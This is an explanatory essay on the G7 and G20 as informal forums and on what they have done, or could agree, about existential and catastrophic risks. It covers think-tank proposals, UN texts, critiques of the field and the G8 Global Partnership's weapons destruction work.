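# Existential risk at the G7 and G20: what the forums have done and what they could agree

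## What are the G7 and G20, and what can they decide?

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal groups of governments whose leaders meet once a year to coordinate policy. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G20 has 21 members: the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries, including China, India, Russia and all the G7 countries. Both groups were formed in response to economic trouble and still spend most of their time on economic policy. Leaders have also used them to make promises about weapons, epidemics, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Whether they could treat the survival of humanity as a shared priority depends first on what kind of bodies they are.

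### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A collapse that left survivors with no prospect of ever rebuilding would therefore count. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations office that deals with disasters, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with coining the term.

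Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering any risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. Researchers often set a numerical threshold for it. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, put it at the death of at least a tenth of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani use the same figure but concede that it is arbitrary, and other scholars prefer a quarter.

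The Black Death was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Historians' estimates vary, but the plague may well have killed more than a tenth of humanity in the fourteenth century, and the societies it struck recovered. Very few other events in recorded history come close to killing a tenth of humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed about 5.4% of the people then alive, on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, and the reported toll of Covid-19 is around 7 million.

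There are too few past cases to calculate the odds of an existential catastrophe the way an insurer calculates the odds of a flood. The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance at about 1 in 6 over the next century. The largest single contributor was AI that does not share human aims, at 1 in 10. Ord attached large uncertainties to these numbers, and critics call them subjective guesses, so they are better read as a ranking of risks than as measurements.

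The dangers usually listed are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, advanced AI, and natural events such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. According to research that Sundaram and Mani summarise, the natural events are unlikely to end humanity, but the risk from the dangers people create is much less certain. Each danger has its own mix of treaties, agencies and expert networks, though some have almost none. Rhodes and Kemp mapped these arrangements and found no central body with the power to coordinate a response to global catastrophic risks or to watch for new ones. This gap explains the interest in the G7 and G20, where heads of government can take up any subject they choose.

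### How the forums began

The G7 came out of the first oil crisis. France hosted the first summit at Rambouillet in 1975, with West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada joined a year later and the European Commission in 1977, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). Russia joined in 1998, making the group the G8 until the other members excluded Russia in 2014 over its seizure of Crimea.

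The Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview* explains that the G7's founders, French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and German chancellor Helmut Schmidt, wanted a small group because they had lost patience with the formality of large international organisations. They deliberately gave it no legal basis and no permanent staff.

The G20 began as a forum for finance ministers and central bank governors. Dobson's *The G20 and its position within global governance* credits the idea largely to Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, and the US treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers. An earlier group of 33 countries had proved unwieldy, so they chose a shorter list, and the G20 first met in Berlin at the end of 1999. It remained a ministers' forum until November 2008, when President George W. Bush hosted the countries' leaders in Washington during the banking crisis. The leaders have continued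 to meet since. The African Union joined in 2023 and is the only member added so far.

### What the forums can and cannot do

The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", in the words of the French Foreign Ministry. The G20's members describe their group similarly. They reviewed its first full cycle of chairmanships, and the resulting *G20@20 Review* (2025), by South Africa's G20 Presidency, defines the group's informality as the absence of a charter, a treaty or a permanent secretariat.

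A G7 or G20 summit cannot pass a law, fine a member that ignores a promise, or send inspectors. Neither forum has its own funds. The country that holds the presidency supplies the officials and meeting rooms for a year, and then another member takes over.

Leaders can use the powers they already hold at home. They can promise to change their own policies, put money into a new fund, found a new institution, ask the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Health Organization to do work, or help advance treaty talks that have stalled elsewhere. When they are committed, the effect can be quick. G20 governments coordinated their stimulus spending during the financial crisis of 2008–09, and in 2020 they agreed to suspend debt payments for poor countries hit by the pandemic.

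Members rate those two episodes most highly. In the survey behind the review, which 20 of the 21 members answered, they told South Africa's G20 Presidency that the G20 works best in a crisis. That strength helps less with existential risks, because governments learn to respond well from past disasters, and an extinction would leave them no second attempt. They have to do the useful work beforehand, when no emergency is forcing leaders to agree.

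Three quarters of members think the G20 has become less effective over time, and they blame geopolitical tension, an agenda that has grown too long, and poor continuity from one year to the next. To fix this, members want to narrow the agenda and concentrate on subjects that directly affect economic growth. A proposal about human survival would therefore have to show its economic relevance, as health did. Leaders made their first G20 commitments on global health only in 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

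Few members want firmer rules. Four in five consider the G20's present level of informality appropriate, although 35% judge the G20 ineffective at carrying out what it has already agreed. Some also argued against closer monitoring, because they believe governments reach consensus only because nothing they sign is binding. If they are right, trying to make G20 commitments stricter would lead governments to agree to fewer of them.

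### A year in the chair

The presidency, the member that chairs the forum for the year, starts the process. The G7 presidency rotates among the seven countries each January, while the G20 presidency rotates among five regional groups. The United States holds the G20 presidency for 2026, and Britain will follow in 2027.

**Priorities.** Each new chair announces its priorities for the year. France made global economic imbalances the theme of its G7 year in 2026. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* describes how the United States promised to return the G20 to economic growth and organised its priorities around four working groups, on regulation, energy, technology and trade. The G20 had 21 working groups a year earlier. Setting priorities is the chair's greatest power, because a subject that has no meeting rarely gets a paragraph in the forum's final statement. A government that wants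 the forum to discuss extinction risks has its best chance in the year it holds the chair, though the next chair may drop the topic.

**Ministers and working groups.** Officials meet through the year to draft proposals. Ministers then adopt their own texts, and parts of these go to the leaders. France ran seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups for the G7 in 2026. The G20 has two tracks. Finance ministers and central bankers run one, and the leaders' personal representatives oversee the other, which covers subjects ranging from health to digital policy.

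**Outside advice.** Engagement groups, which bring together businesses, trade unions, think tanks, scientists and others, send recommendations to both forums. Both have had 13 of these groups in recent years. A typical paper, by Gordon, Khasru and Villafranca (2023) in *Building Comprehensive Global Security*, prepared by the think-tank group Think7 for Japan's G7 presidency, urged more investment in preventing pandemics and natural disasters. Governments can ignore such papers. Global Affairs Canada describes the G20 groups' recommendations as non-binding, and only a quarter of G20 members told South Africa's G20 presidency that the current way of consulting the groups is effective.

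**Negotiation.** Officials known as sherpas negotiate the leaders' text. France's sherpa for both forums is the president's diplomatic adviser. For the 2026 G7 summit, the sherpas first met at Versailles on 20–23 January, five months before the leaders, according to the G7 Research Group's *Analysis on the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026). For the G20, the Russian daily Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) reported at the start of October that the sherpas had held their third meeting, in Washington, and discussed a draft declaration. Their last meeting is due on 10–12 December, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026).

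**Summit.** Leaders then meet, settle whatever the sherpas could not, and adopt a communiqué, also called a declaration, most of which was written months earlier. The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14–15 December.

The next chair then draws up its own list. To provide some continuity, the G20 has since 2011 had a "troika", in which the previous, current and incoming presidencies work together. Fewer than half of the members think it does much to follow up old commitments. In 2026 it did not function in its usual form, because President Trump declined to invite South Africa, the previous chair, to the American meetings. The Lowy Institute warns that without the troika the G20 depends more on the current chair's preferences.

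### When one member refuses

The South African institute IEJ (2025) points out that the G20 needs all of its members to agree to a declaration. The G7 also works by consensus, whereas the UN General Assembly votes. In both forums, any government can therefore hold up a sentence in the working group that drafts it, at the ministers' meeting, among the sherpas, or at the summit itself.

Instead of refusing outright, a government can offer its consent in exchange for weaker wording, so that "will" becomes "aim to", a deadline disappears, or a clause such as "in line with national circumstances" lets every government avoid the commitment. Outsiders don't see most of this bargaining, so dilution is harder to document than a veto.

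At a meeting of G20 finance ministers in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026, China vetoed four of the draft's 17 paragraphs. According to Axios (2026), one dealt with the Strait of Hormuz and current wars, two with trade imbalances and the IMF's scrutiny of them, and one with restructuring the debts of poor countries. One of the paragraphs on imbalances included a cautious request for the IMF and another organisation "to consider improving their data sources as appropriate".

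Kirton (2026) suggests two possible reasons in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*. Chinese officials may have been saving concessions for President Xi Jinping's coming talks with Trump, or the American hosts may have insisted too hard on their own wording.

The United States then issued the text on its own authority, as chairs usually do in such cases. A footnote to the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) lists four paragraphs by number and records that all members present except China agreed to them. All members present therefore agreed to the other thirteen, but this does not include South Africa, which was not invited.

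A chair's statement can also leave unclear who disagreed. After ministers met in Washington in April, the US Treasury's *Chair's Statement of the United States G20 Presidency* (2026) used the phrase "Many members raised the importance of" keeping food and fertiliser moving. This suggests that support was broad but not unanimous, without identifying who held back. South Africa had issued a similar "chair's summary" when finance ministers failed to agree in Cape Town in 2025, as Roelf and Kihara reported for Reuters. Several G20 finance meetings since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have ended without a communiqué.

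The remaining option is to go ahead without the objector. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and told South Africa to publish no more than a chair's statement, according to OPB's *G20 summit closes in South Africa after U.S. absence* (2025). President Cyril Ramaphosa replied that "we will not be bullied", and the summit produced a joint declaration. Chatham House's *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025) judged that the declaration had minimal effect. This expert comment was published only two days after the summit closed, but its judgment is hard to fault, because a declaration's weight depends on the governments behind it and the group's largest economy was absent.

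A shorter agenda does not guarantee consensus. Energy ministers reached consensus on four outcomes in Houston in September 2026. At the trade ministers' meeting in Milwaukee, members condemned the use of food as a weapon but failed to agree on forced labour or excess industrial capacity, both subjects the Americans had chosen.

### Promises, standards, bodies and treaties

When a communiqué does emerge, the things in it differ a good deal in strength.

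Most G7 and G20 decisions are non-binding political promises, which create no duty under international law. During the financial crisis, G20 leaders pledged to put up no new barriers to trade or investment, and they asked the World Trade Organization and two other bodies to report on whether members complied. A government that broke the pledge risked embarrassment in the reports, but no other government could take it to court for breaking its promise to the G20.

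A technical standard is more exact. It sets out what a regulator, bank or company should do, and usually takes effect once governments write it into national rules. For example, the Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. At Asheville, the finance ministers renewed their support for these standards and called on countries to supervise banks accordingly.

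Leaders can also set up a standing body, whose staff keep working after the summit ends and the chair passes to another country. The G20 did this when it created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for weaknesses. Such a body may have no legal power over states, but it provides the continuity that the forums most lack.

States can make binding commitments only through a treaty or an equivalent legal agreement. They negotiate and sign a text, then ratify it, often through a vote in parliament. International law then requires them to keep the commitments they made to one another. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The G7 and G20 cannot create such obligations by adopting a communiqué, but their members can agree at a summit to negotiate a treaty.

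A treaty can be binding without being enforced. Rhodes and Kemp compare the Biological Weapons Convention with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are both binding. The chemical convention has an organisation of about 500 people with an annual budget of around €70 million, and its inspectors check what states declare. At the time of their study, the biological convention had a support unit of three people and no system of verification; an attempt to negotiate one failed in the early 2000s. Even if summit promises became binding, there would still be the question of who would check that states kept them.

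### Seven members or twenty-one

The G7 agrees more easily than the G20. It has no formal membership criteria, but CFR, a US think tank, observes that all its members are wealthy democracies. The French Foreign Ministry attributes the frankness of the G7's discussions to the shared values of democracy, human rights and free markets. The seven countries produced about 45% of the world's economic output in 2025. China is not a member, and Russia has not been one since 2014.

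That gap might be tolerable in a trade dispute, but it is serious for the dangers listed above. Three G7 members have nuclear weapons, and the G20 adds Russia, China and India. The companies that build the most capable AI models are mainly American and Chinese. Even if all seven G7 governments made fully binding commitments, they could leave much of the danger unaddressed.

The G20 includes nearly everyone a deal would need. Its members account for roughly 80% of world output and 60% of the world's people. They also disagree about more than the G7's members do. Brazil, India and Indonesia belong alongside what CFR calls "influential autocracies such as China, Russia, and Saudi Arabia", and some members are at odds over a war that one of them is fighting. The statements that all 21 members accept tend to require little sacrifice from any of them.

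Gordon and colleagues proposed a division of labour in which the G7 works with the G20 to find the areas where cooperation is worth the compromise it requires. This is sensible, but it assumes that the G7 members can first agree on a position among themselves. In 2026 the Banque de France described the G7's goal as finding "points of convergence despite disagreements", which is modest for a forum whose members are supposed to agree easily.

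## Who has asked the forums to take up existential risk, and what did they ask for?

The requests have come mainly from researchers and think tanks, sometimes with government funding. Finland's foreign ministry paid for an early one, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), written by researchers in Oxford. The report addressed the international community at large and suggested that the UN General Assembly was the most likely place for a declaration on human survival. Think tanks later addressed similar requests specifically to the G7 and G20, and some of the vocabulary has since entered UN texts.

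### The Finnish-backed report of 2017

The researchers collected more than 100 ideas at three workshops, held in Oxford and at the foreign ministry in Helsinki. With help from over 50 academics and policymakers, they narrowed these to three recommendations.

One concerned research on geoengineering, particularly cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, most probably with a haze of particles in the stratosphere. This is the only known way to lower temperatures quickly and cheaply, so the researchers expected governments to feel strong pressure to use it once climate damage mounts. But if a thick haze were masking a lot of warming, and a war or pandemic stopped the spraying for more than a few months, the warming would arrive very fast.

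No treaty dealt specifically with the technique. The Convention on Biological Diversity covers only one of the relevant harms, and the United States is not a party to it. The researchers therefore asked governments to work towards rules for research. They thought that a legal regime for computer modelling would be excessive, but that outdoor tests that could harm a neighbouring country might need international rules. They took no position on whether to regulate actual use yet, because experts disagreed.

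On pandemics, they asked for international plans for a severe outbreak of an engineered pathogen, and for exercises to test those plans. Most planning at the time dealt with natural outbreaks in one country or region. Planners who did consider a deliberate attack tended to assume a familiar disease such as plague or smallpox, rather than one altered to be more dangerous. Exercises can change policy, as in 2002, when the US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, partly because a smallpox exercise had exposed poor preparation.

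Secrecy makes joint planning difficult, because countries may have to reveal what their biological defences can do. The researchers therefore suspected that thorough planning would work only among states with deep strategic trust. They suggested starting with groups that already coordinate closely, such as the EU or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The G7 fits that description much better than the G20.

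Most broadly, the Global Priorities Project recommended that governments recognise existential risk explicitly and as a whole. A UN General Assembly resolution could acknowledge that humanity might go extinct, list the main concerns and express a wish to act. The project also suggested further reports, courses for officials, political representatives for future generations, and a small UN office for existential risk, initially housed in an existing agency.

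The researchers acknowledged that a resolution would do little by itself, since most governments would carry on as before. But negotiators could cite the text later, and many officials would learn about the subject while drafting it. A weak office could even do harm, because other agencies might assume that it was already dealing with the problem.

They also considered a binding option but decided against it. Governments could in theory make it a crime against humanity to recklessly create a significant risk of extinction, but that would mean amending the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which key states have not ratified. When the report came out, the University of Oxford nonetheless listed "enshrining specific commitments into international law" among the possible steps in *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, without specifying which commitments.

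### Two requests to the G7

In 2022, when Germany held the G7 presidency, the think-tank group Think7 published a plan for a new UN body. Kostakos and Gleckman (2022), in *A Global Resilience Council as a "UN Security Council"*, argued that the Security Council has authority over armed conflict but no institution has comparable authority over a pandemic or the climate crisis. They attributed this gap to the way the UN divides its work among agencies that mirror national ministries. The UN climate convention, for example, can set goals but cannot direct the other agencies, the ministries or the companies whose decisions determine emissions.

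Their Global Resilience Council would decide when a serious threat to "human security" existed. It would begin with voluntary measures such as fact-finding missions and guidelines. If the governments or companies causing the problem did not comply, it could impose financial penalties or cut trade links. Scientists, parliamentarians, businesses, unions and campaign groups would advise it and help carry out its decisions.

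Kostakos and Gleckman say that creating the council would not require a change to the UN Charter, because the General Assembly and the governing bodies of agencies such as the World Health Organization could create it jointly. That would work for a council that gives advice, but it is hard to see how it could work for one that imposes sanctions. The Security Council can order sanctions because states gave it that power in a treaty, and neither the General Assembly nor the World Health Organization has such a power to pass on to a new council.

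They asked much less of the G7 itself. Its communiqué would mention the need to deal with interconnected dangers and express support for "a representative and inclusive forum within the United Nations". The proposal covers only non-military threats, which leaves out nuclear war.

A year later, for Japan's presidency, *Toward a New Age of Multilateralism* (Engels and Kastrop, 2023) asked the G7 to produce a comprehensive risk report and then earmark money in line with its findings. Engels and Kastrop had in mind dangers including pandemics, climate change, poverty and biodiversity loss. Their request is more practical than asking for a new council, since the seven governments could write the report without anyone else's consent. The link to budgets is the valuable part, because a government that had signed an assessment ranking pandemics above other dangers would find it awkward to spend as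 though they ranked lower.

However, Engels and Kastrop were wary of the G7 acting as a club. They criticised the "climate club" announced at Elmau in 2022, and wanted the G7 to coordinate its proposals with the G20 and the UN wherever possible. They also urged the G7 to support a permanent G20 seat for the African Union.

### The T20's plan for the G20

Think20 (T20) is the think-tank group that advises the G20 presidency. In 2024, when Brazil held the presidency, T20 Brasil published a policy brief on global catastrophic risk, such as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and the disruption of critical global systems. The brief complained that the G20's working group on disaster risk reduction, set up in 2023, lacked an integrated focus on the largest dangers, including advanced AI, escalating conflicts, ecological collapse, pandemics and catastrophic climate change.

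They argued for the G20 first by pointing to gaps in what other international bodies cover. Drawing on the mapping by Rhodes and Kemp, they listed very large volcanic eruptions, advanced AI and solar geoengineering as poorly covered. Even the many agreements on climate change have no specific provisions for unlikely but catastrophic outcomes such as tipping points. The G20 can also start initiatives that larger bodies later take up. For example, the UN climate convention adopted the G20's earlier commitment to phase down inefficient fossil fuel subsidies.

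The paper suggested that the G20 focus on economic effects, such as disrupted trade and financial collapse. This is probably its best argument, because the members want to concentrate on growth, and even finance ministers with no interest in philosophy already worry about a financial collapse.

T20 Brasil made five recommendations:

1. Leaders should recognise global catastrophic risk as a global priority in their communiqué, including its effects on inequality, and instruct the disaster working group to draw up a plan.
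2. The working group should add an "Action Agenda 7" on catastrophic risk to its programme, or else widen its existing work on early warning. The wider version would include a technical paper to settle the G20's definition, map what other bodies do and estimate the money and technology required.
3. A task force of UN disaster officials, other international organisations, academics and civil society groups should look for gaps in governance and advise the G20 on filling them, including gaps in emergency preparedness.
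4. The G20 should turn the task force's findings into guidelines. Some would be about reducing the risks, and others about keeping emergency responses fair, inclusive and democratic.
5. The G20 should use its position to coordinate with other bodies, including the G7, the OECD, the BRICS group, the World Health Organization and the UN's Summit of the Future, which was then a few months away.

The authors imagined that, if all this went well, a steering group would coordinate work on catastrophic risk, much as the Financial Stability Board does for finance. The G20 could also shape whatever replaces the Sendai Framework, the UN's disaster agreement, after 2030.

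They also proposed fallbacks in case of trouble. If other institutions resented the intrusion, the G20 should limit itself to setting the agenda. If members disagreed about whether the subject matters, it should stick to technical work. It could delegate dangers outside its economic competence to the UN. Each fallback is sensible, but a G20 that adopted all three would name the problem and then pass it to the UN's disaster office, which has no authority over nuclear arsenals or AI companies.

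The plan also relies heavily on one working group, and a new chair can rearrange the working groups. The American agenda is shorter, so a government that wanted to propose "Action Agenda 7" this year would have struggled to find a meeting for it.

### How the idea entered official texts

Governments had used similar language long before the think tanks wrote to the G7 and G20. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, acknowledged in a 1997 declaration on future generations that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened". The Sendai Framework of 2015 was meant for disasters of every size, but the Global Priorities Project found no discussion of existential risks in it.

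The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the term "existential risk" prominently in *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report on the future of international cooperation. He wrote that humanity had been able to cause its own extinction since the start of the nuclear age, and that technology, climate change and diseases from animals were adding to the dangers. He called for an effort to define and identify the "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face".

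Two years later the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction published a study that took up this request, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). The study started from 302 hazards that the office had catalogued with the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. It asked experts which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 responses. All 26 experts who gave a view on international armed conflict thought that it could. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no.

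The ten hazards with the strongest agreement include nuclear winter, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and the gases from large volcanic eruptions. Respondents also pointed to climate change and AI, which the catalogue lacked. The list is a little odd, since it puts harmful algal blooms alongside nuclear weapons. This is partly because the method measured how many experts thought a hazard could escalate, not how likely it was to do so. More usefully, Stauffer and colleagues concluded that governments have built their systems for events of known frequency and manageable severity, and that these systems are unfit for the worst cases.

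The phrase "existential risk" reached heads of government in 2024. The July draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) described leaders as "confronted by a growing range of catastrophic and existential risks". The final version, which leaders adopted that September at the Summit of the Future, kept both adjectives and added that people's own choices cause many of these risks. But negotiators softened the next line, removing the word "irreversibly" from a warning about tipping into a future of crisis and breakdown.

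Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and some other countries proposed a last-minute amendment to the UN's Pact for the Future. It would have ruled out intervention in matters of national sovereignty and played down the role of civil society, according to *Pact for the Future*, a news report from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA). States still adopted the Pact by consensus. The objection suggests that at the G20, to which Russia belongs, governments may accept a general statement that the dangers exist but resist any text that implies outside scrutiny of what they do at home.

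The Pact gave the 2017 researchers some of what they wanted. It came with a Declaration on Future Generations, and a sherpa who wants the words "existential risks" in a G20 communiqué can now cite a text that UN members adopted by consensus. The Pact is not binding, however.

The G20's own language on disasters is more general. In the Johannesburg declaration, the G20 (2025) stressed the importance of "prioritising prevention and taking anticipatory action", and of arranging finance in advance. That wording applies to a volcanic winter as well as a flood. A government that wanted the G20 to prepare for the worst cases could present this as an extension of what the leaders at the Johannesburg summit had already endorsed.

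### One agenda or several?

Most of these proposals assume that governments should consider existential risks together. The forums could instead deal with nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI separately, without using the word "existential".

The threat to food supplies illustrates the case for preparing for different risks together. A very large volcanic eruption or the smoke from a nuclear war would fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight. Stauffer and colleagues report estimates that such an eruption could cut the food intake of 1 billion to 2.9 billion people, and that up to 5 billion could starve after a nuclear war. They put the chance of an eruption of this size at 1 in 6 per century, and found no global fund dedicated to preparing for one. The same food reserves and research into food that grows without sunlight would help in either case, but a ministry responsible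 for only one of these risks has little reason to pay for them.

The Global Priorities Project similarly argued that work against several dangers at once tends to be neglected, because it needs coordination among people in different departments who normally work apart. A joint approach can also allow for dangers that nobody has yet identified, whereas separate treaties on known dangers offer no protection against new ones. Few people in 1900 could have predicted nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

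Prevention is different because each danger has its own causes. Inspectors who count warheads, for example, cannot tell whether a laboratory is handling a virus safely. The number of countries needed also varies. One powerful state might be able to deflect an asteroid, but avoiding nuclear war takes the cooperation of most or all governments. The 2017 researchers, who favoured general recognition of existential risk, conceded that general principles are easier to agree on than specific actions but sometimes less effective.

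Consensus rules are another reason to keep the subjects apart. Most of the Asheville text survived China's veto because its paragraphs dealt with separate matters. A single commitment covering every existential risk would give each member several reasons to refuse. A nuclear power that disliked a clause on arsenals could hold up a pandemic clause it would otherwise have accepted.

The Global Priorities Project thought the best strategy was probably a mixture, and that seems right. Governments can assess risks together and share food reserves, medical stockpiles and monitoring for new dangers. The risk report that Engels and Kastrop proposed and the T20's technical paper are both examples of this shared work. Rules about weapons, laboratories or AI models need separate negotiations, with the specialists and states needed for each subject.

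### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) raise a more basic objection, which concerns the researchers who supply the agenda. This criticism comes from within the field, since Kemp also co-wrote the mapping that the T20 brief relied on.

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook "techno-utopian". It combines the hope that enhanced or digital successors to humans could live far better lives than ours, the view that a universe with more happy lives is better, and the belief that effects on the distant future can outweigh those on people alive today. They object that few people share this outlook, yet it has shaped what counts as an existential risk. They do not claim to have refuted any part of it.

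The problem arises from the second half of the usual definition, the loss of humanity's potential, because nobody can say what threatens that potential without deciding what it is. In Bostrom's account, fulfilling it requires technological maturity. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would, which most people would probably find strange.

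Cremer and Kemp also worry about the remedies. Governments have often used emergencies to escape normal limits on their power, and they could use the threat of extinction to excuse almost anything. Fear of sudden nuclear war led to the US president alone being able to order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has discussed constant worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could devastate civilisation. By contrast, Cremer and Kemp argue, researchers rarely ask how to stop a dangerous technology, although it can be done. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of weather modification and seems to have curtailed research into it.

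They recommend that researchers study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, state their assumptions, and borrow better methods from climate science and disaster research. Above all, they want citizens' assemblies to examine proposed policies, because ordinary people will bear the consequences.

Although governments make the decisions, Cremer and Kemp argue that these scholars have sought influence and gained it, as the appearance of existential risk in Guterres's 2021 report shows. The UN disaster office's study supports their point. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation, paid for the study's survey and literature review. Two of the seven authors worked there, and two others came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A small community therefore did much of the work, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

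A stronger reply is that the philosophical dispute hardly matters if governments confine themselves to extinction and mass death. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. The T20 brief largely takes this approach. It asks the G20 to act on global catastrophic risk, which it describes in terms of deaths and broken systems. The case for action also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future lives. The Global Priorities Project made the argument from future lives but warned against too much confidence in it, and also appealed to fairness between generations. Governments already accept this principle when they plan nuclear waste storage, in some cases for a million years ahead.

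Disagreement remains about public judgement. The 2017 researchers cited a 1992 experiment in which one group said it would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, a second said $78 for 20,000 birds, and a third said $88 for 200,000. If people are this insensitive to scale, they may treat extinction much like a smaller disaster. Cremer and Kemp reply that the public is often more cautious than its government, and point to citizens' assemblies that have recommended sweeping measures on climate change.

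The bird experiment is weak evidence against assemblies, because people answering a survey quickly haven't heard experts or argued among themselves before reaching a judgement. The climate assemblies are not conclusive either, because their members had decades of measurements to consider, and an assembly on engineered pathogens or advanced AI would have far less evidence.

The G7 and G20 are poor places for this kind of scrutiny. Sherpas negotiate in private, and several G20 governments do not answer to voters. The T20's task force would at least consult people outside government, and it could not compel anyone. The objection applies much more strongly to the Global Resilience Council. Its members would decide what counts as a threat to humanity and could punish those they held responsible, while citizens' groups would only advise.

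## What have the forums done about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons?

Since 1987 the G7's members have restricted exports of missile technology, and since 2002 they have paid to destroy old weapons and secure dangerous materials, at first mainly in Russia. They have done much less about the nuclear weapons that three of them own. The G20 has mostly left the subject alone, but at the 2022 Bali summit its leaders, with Russia's consent, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

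### The $20 billion partnership

The Soviet Union left Russia with about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, a fleet of ageing nuclear submarines and thousands of weapons scientists with little work. The United States began helping with the clean-up in the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would buy or steal whatever remained.

The G8, which then included Russia, launched the Global Partnership against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction at its June 2002 summit in Kananaskis, Canada (G8, 2002). The leaders promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years. The United States pledged half and the other members the rest, according to World Politics Review's *Future Global Nonproliferation Partnership Would Need More Follow-Through*. The leaders set four priorities: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling retired nuclear submarines,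 disposing of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs), and finding civilian work for weapons scientists.

The Partnership had no common fund. Each donor chose its projects and agreed terms with Russia. It paid from its own budget, or could cancel some Russian debt in exchange for work on a project. The G8's guidelines called for audits, site access for donors' representatives, and milestones for each project. Donors could enforce these agreements by suspending or ending payment for a project that missed its milestones, a means of enforcement that summit promises usually lack.

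A country without its own agreement with Russia could work through a country that had one. For example, the G8 reported in 2004 that Canada had funded a railway at the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, and that Britain had helped get it built. Fourteen countries and the European Union eventually contributed to the plant.

The Russian plants suggest that governments can share equipment and money despite the secrecy that worried the Finnish-backed researchers. *The forgotten science of cooperative threat reduction*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how Germany supplied incinerators and equipment for draining munitions, while foreigners stayed out of the most sensitive areas and Russia used its own designs.

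The G8 (2011) published its results after nine years, along with a separate assessment of what to do next. The two documents give this picture:

| Priority | Position by early 2011 |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 19,600 tonnes destroyed, nearly half of Russia's stock |
| Retired nuclear submarines | 190 of 198 dismantled |
| Fissile material | The United States and Russia had each promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium |
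| Weapons scientists | More than 4,000 research projects and training activities funded |

Members of the G8's Global Partnership helped remove 539 highly radioactive generators that had powered Russian lighthouses. Russia has finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. The United States and Russia also agreed to dispose of enough plutonium for 17,000 warheads in total, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016.

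The Partnership deserves only part of the credit. Russia paid for much of the work, including most of the cost of two of the chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention also required Russia to destroy the weapons, although it might have taken much longer without help.

These were also not the weapons most likely to cause a global catastrophe. Chemical weapons can kill thousands of people, but it is hard to see how they could kill a tenth of humanity. The retired submarines were mainly a danger to the seas around them and a possible source of nuclear material. Plutonium matters more for existential risk, but the main result on plutonium was a promise that lapsed.

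### The Partnership after Russia

Renewing the funding was harder than raising it the first time. Before the 2007 summit at Heiligendamm, American officials lobbied for a second $20 billion, but the leaders concentrated on other subjects. In 2009 the G8 admitted that members still had to turn some of their original pledges into projects. Leaders agreed in 2011 to continue the partnership beyond its first ten years. By the end of those ten years, partners had allocated about $21 billion. The G8's (2011) assessment of the options left each government to decide its future spending.

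When the other members excluded Russia from the G8 in 2014, the Partnership lost the country it was set up to help. It survived partly because most of the work in Russia was complete, members had agreed in 2008 to take on projects worldwide, and there was no founding treaty to renegotiate. Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership* describes how biosecurity became a higher priority from 2014. Since 2021, members have added work on biological risks in Africa and help for Ukraine against chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

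The Partnership now has 31 members, and whoever chairs the G7 also chairs it. Officials meet twice a year to compare threats and match donors with projects. In 2025, when Canada was chair, members carried out 344 projects in 158 countries, according to *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership* (Davenport, 2026). Nearly half concerned nuclear and radiological security, and 56 concerned chemical weapons. Some of the chemical projects dealt with Russia's use of toxic chemicals in Ukraine, which followed the destruction of Russia's declared chemical weapons.

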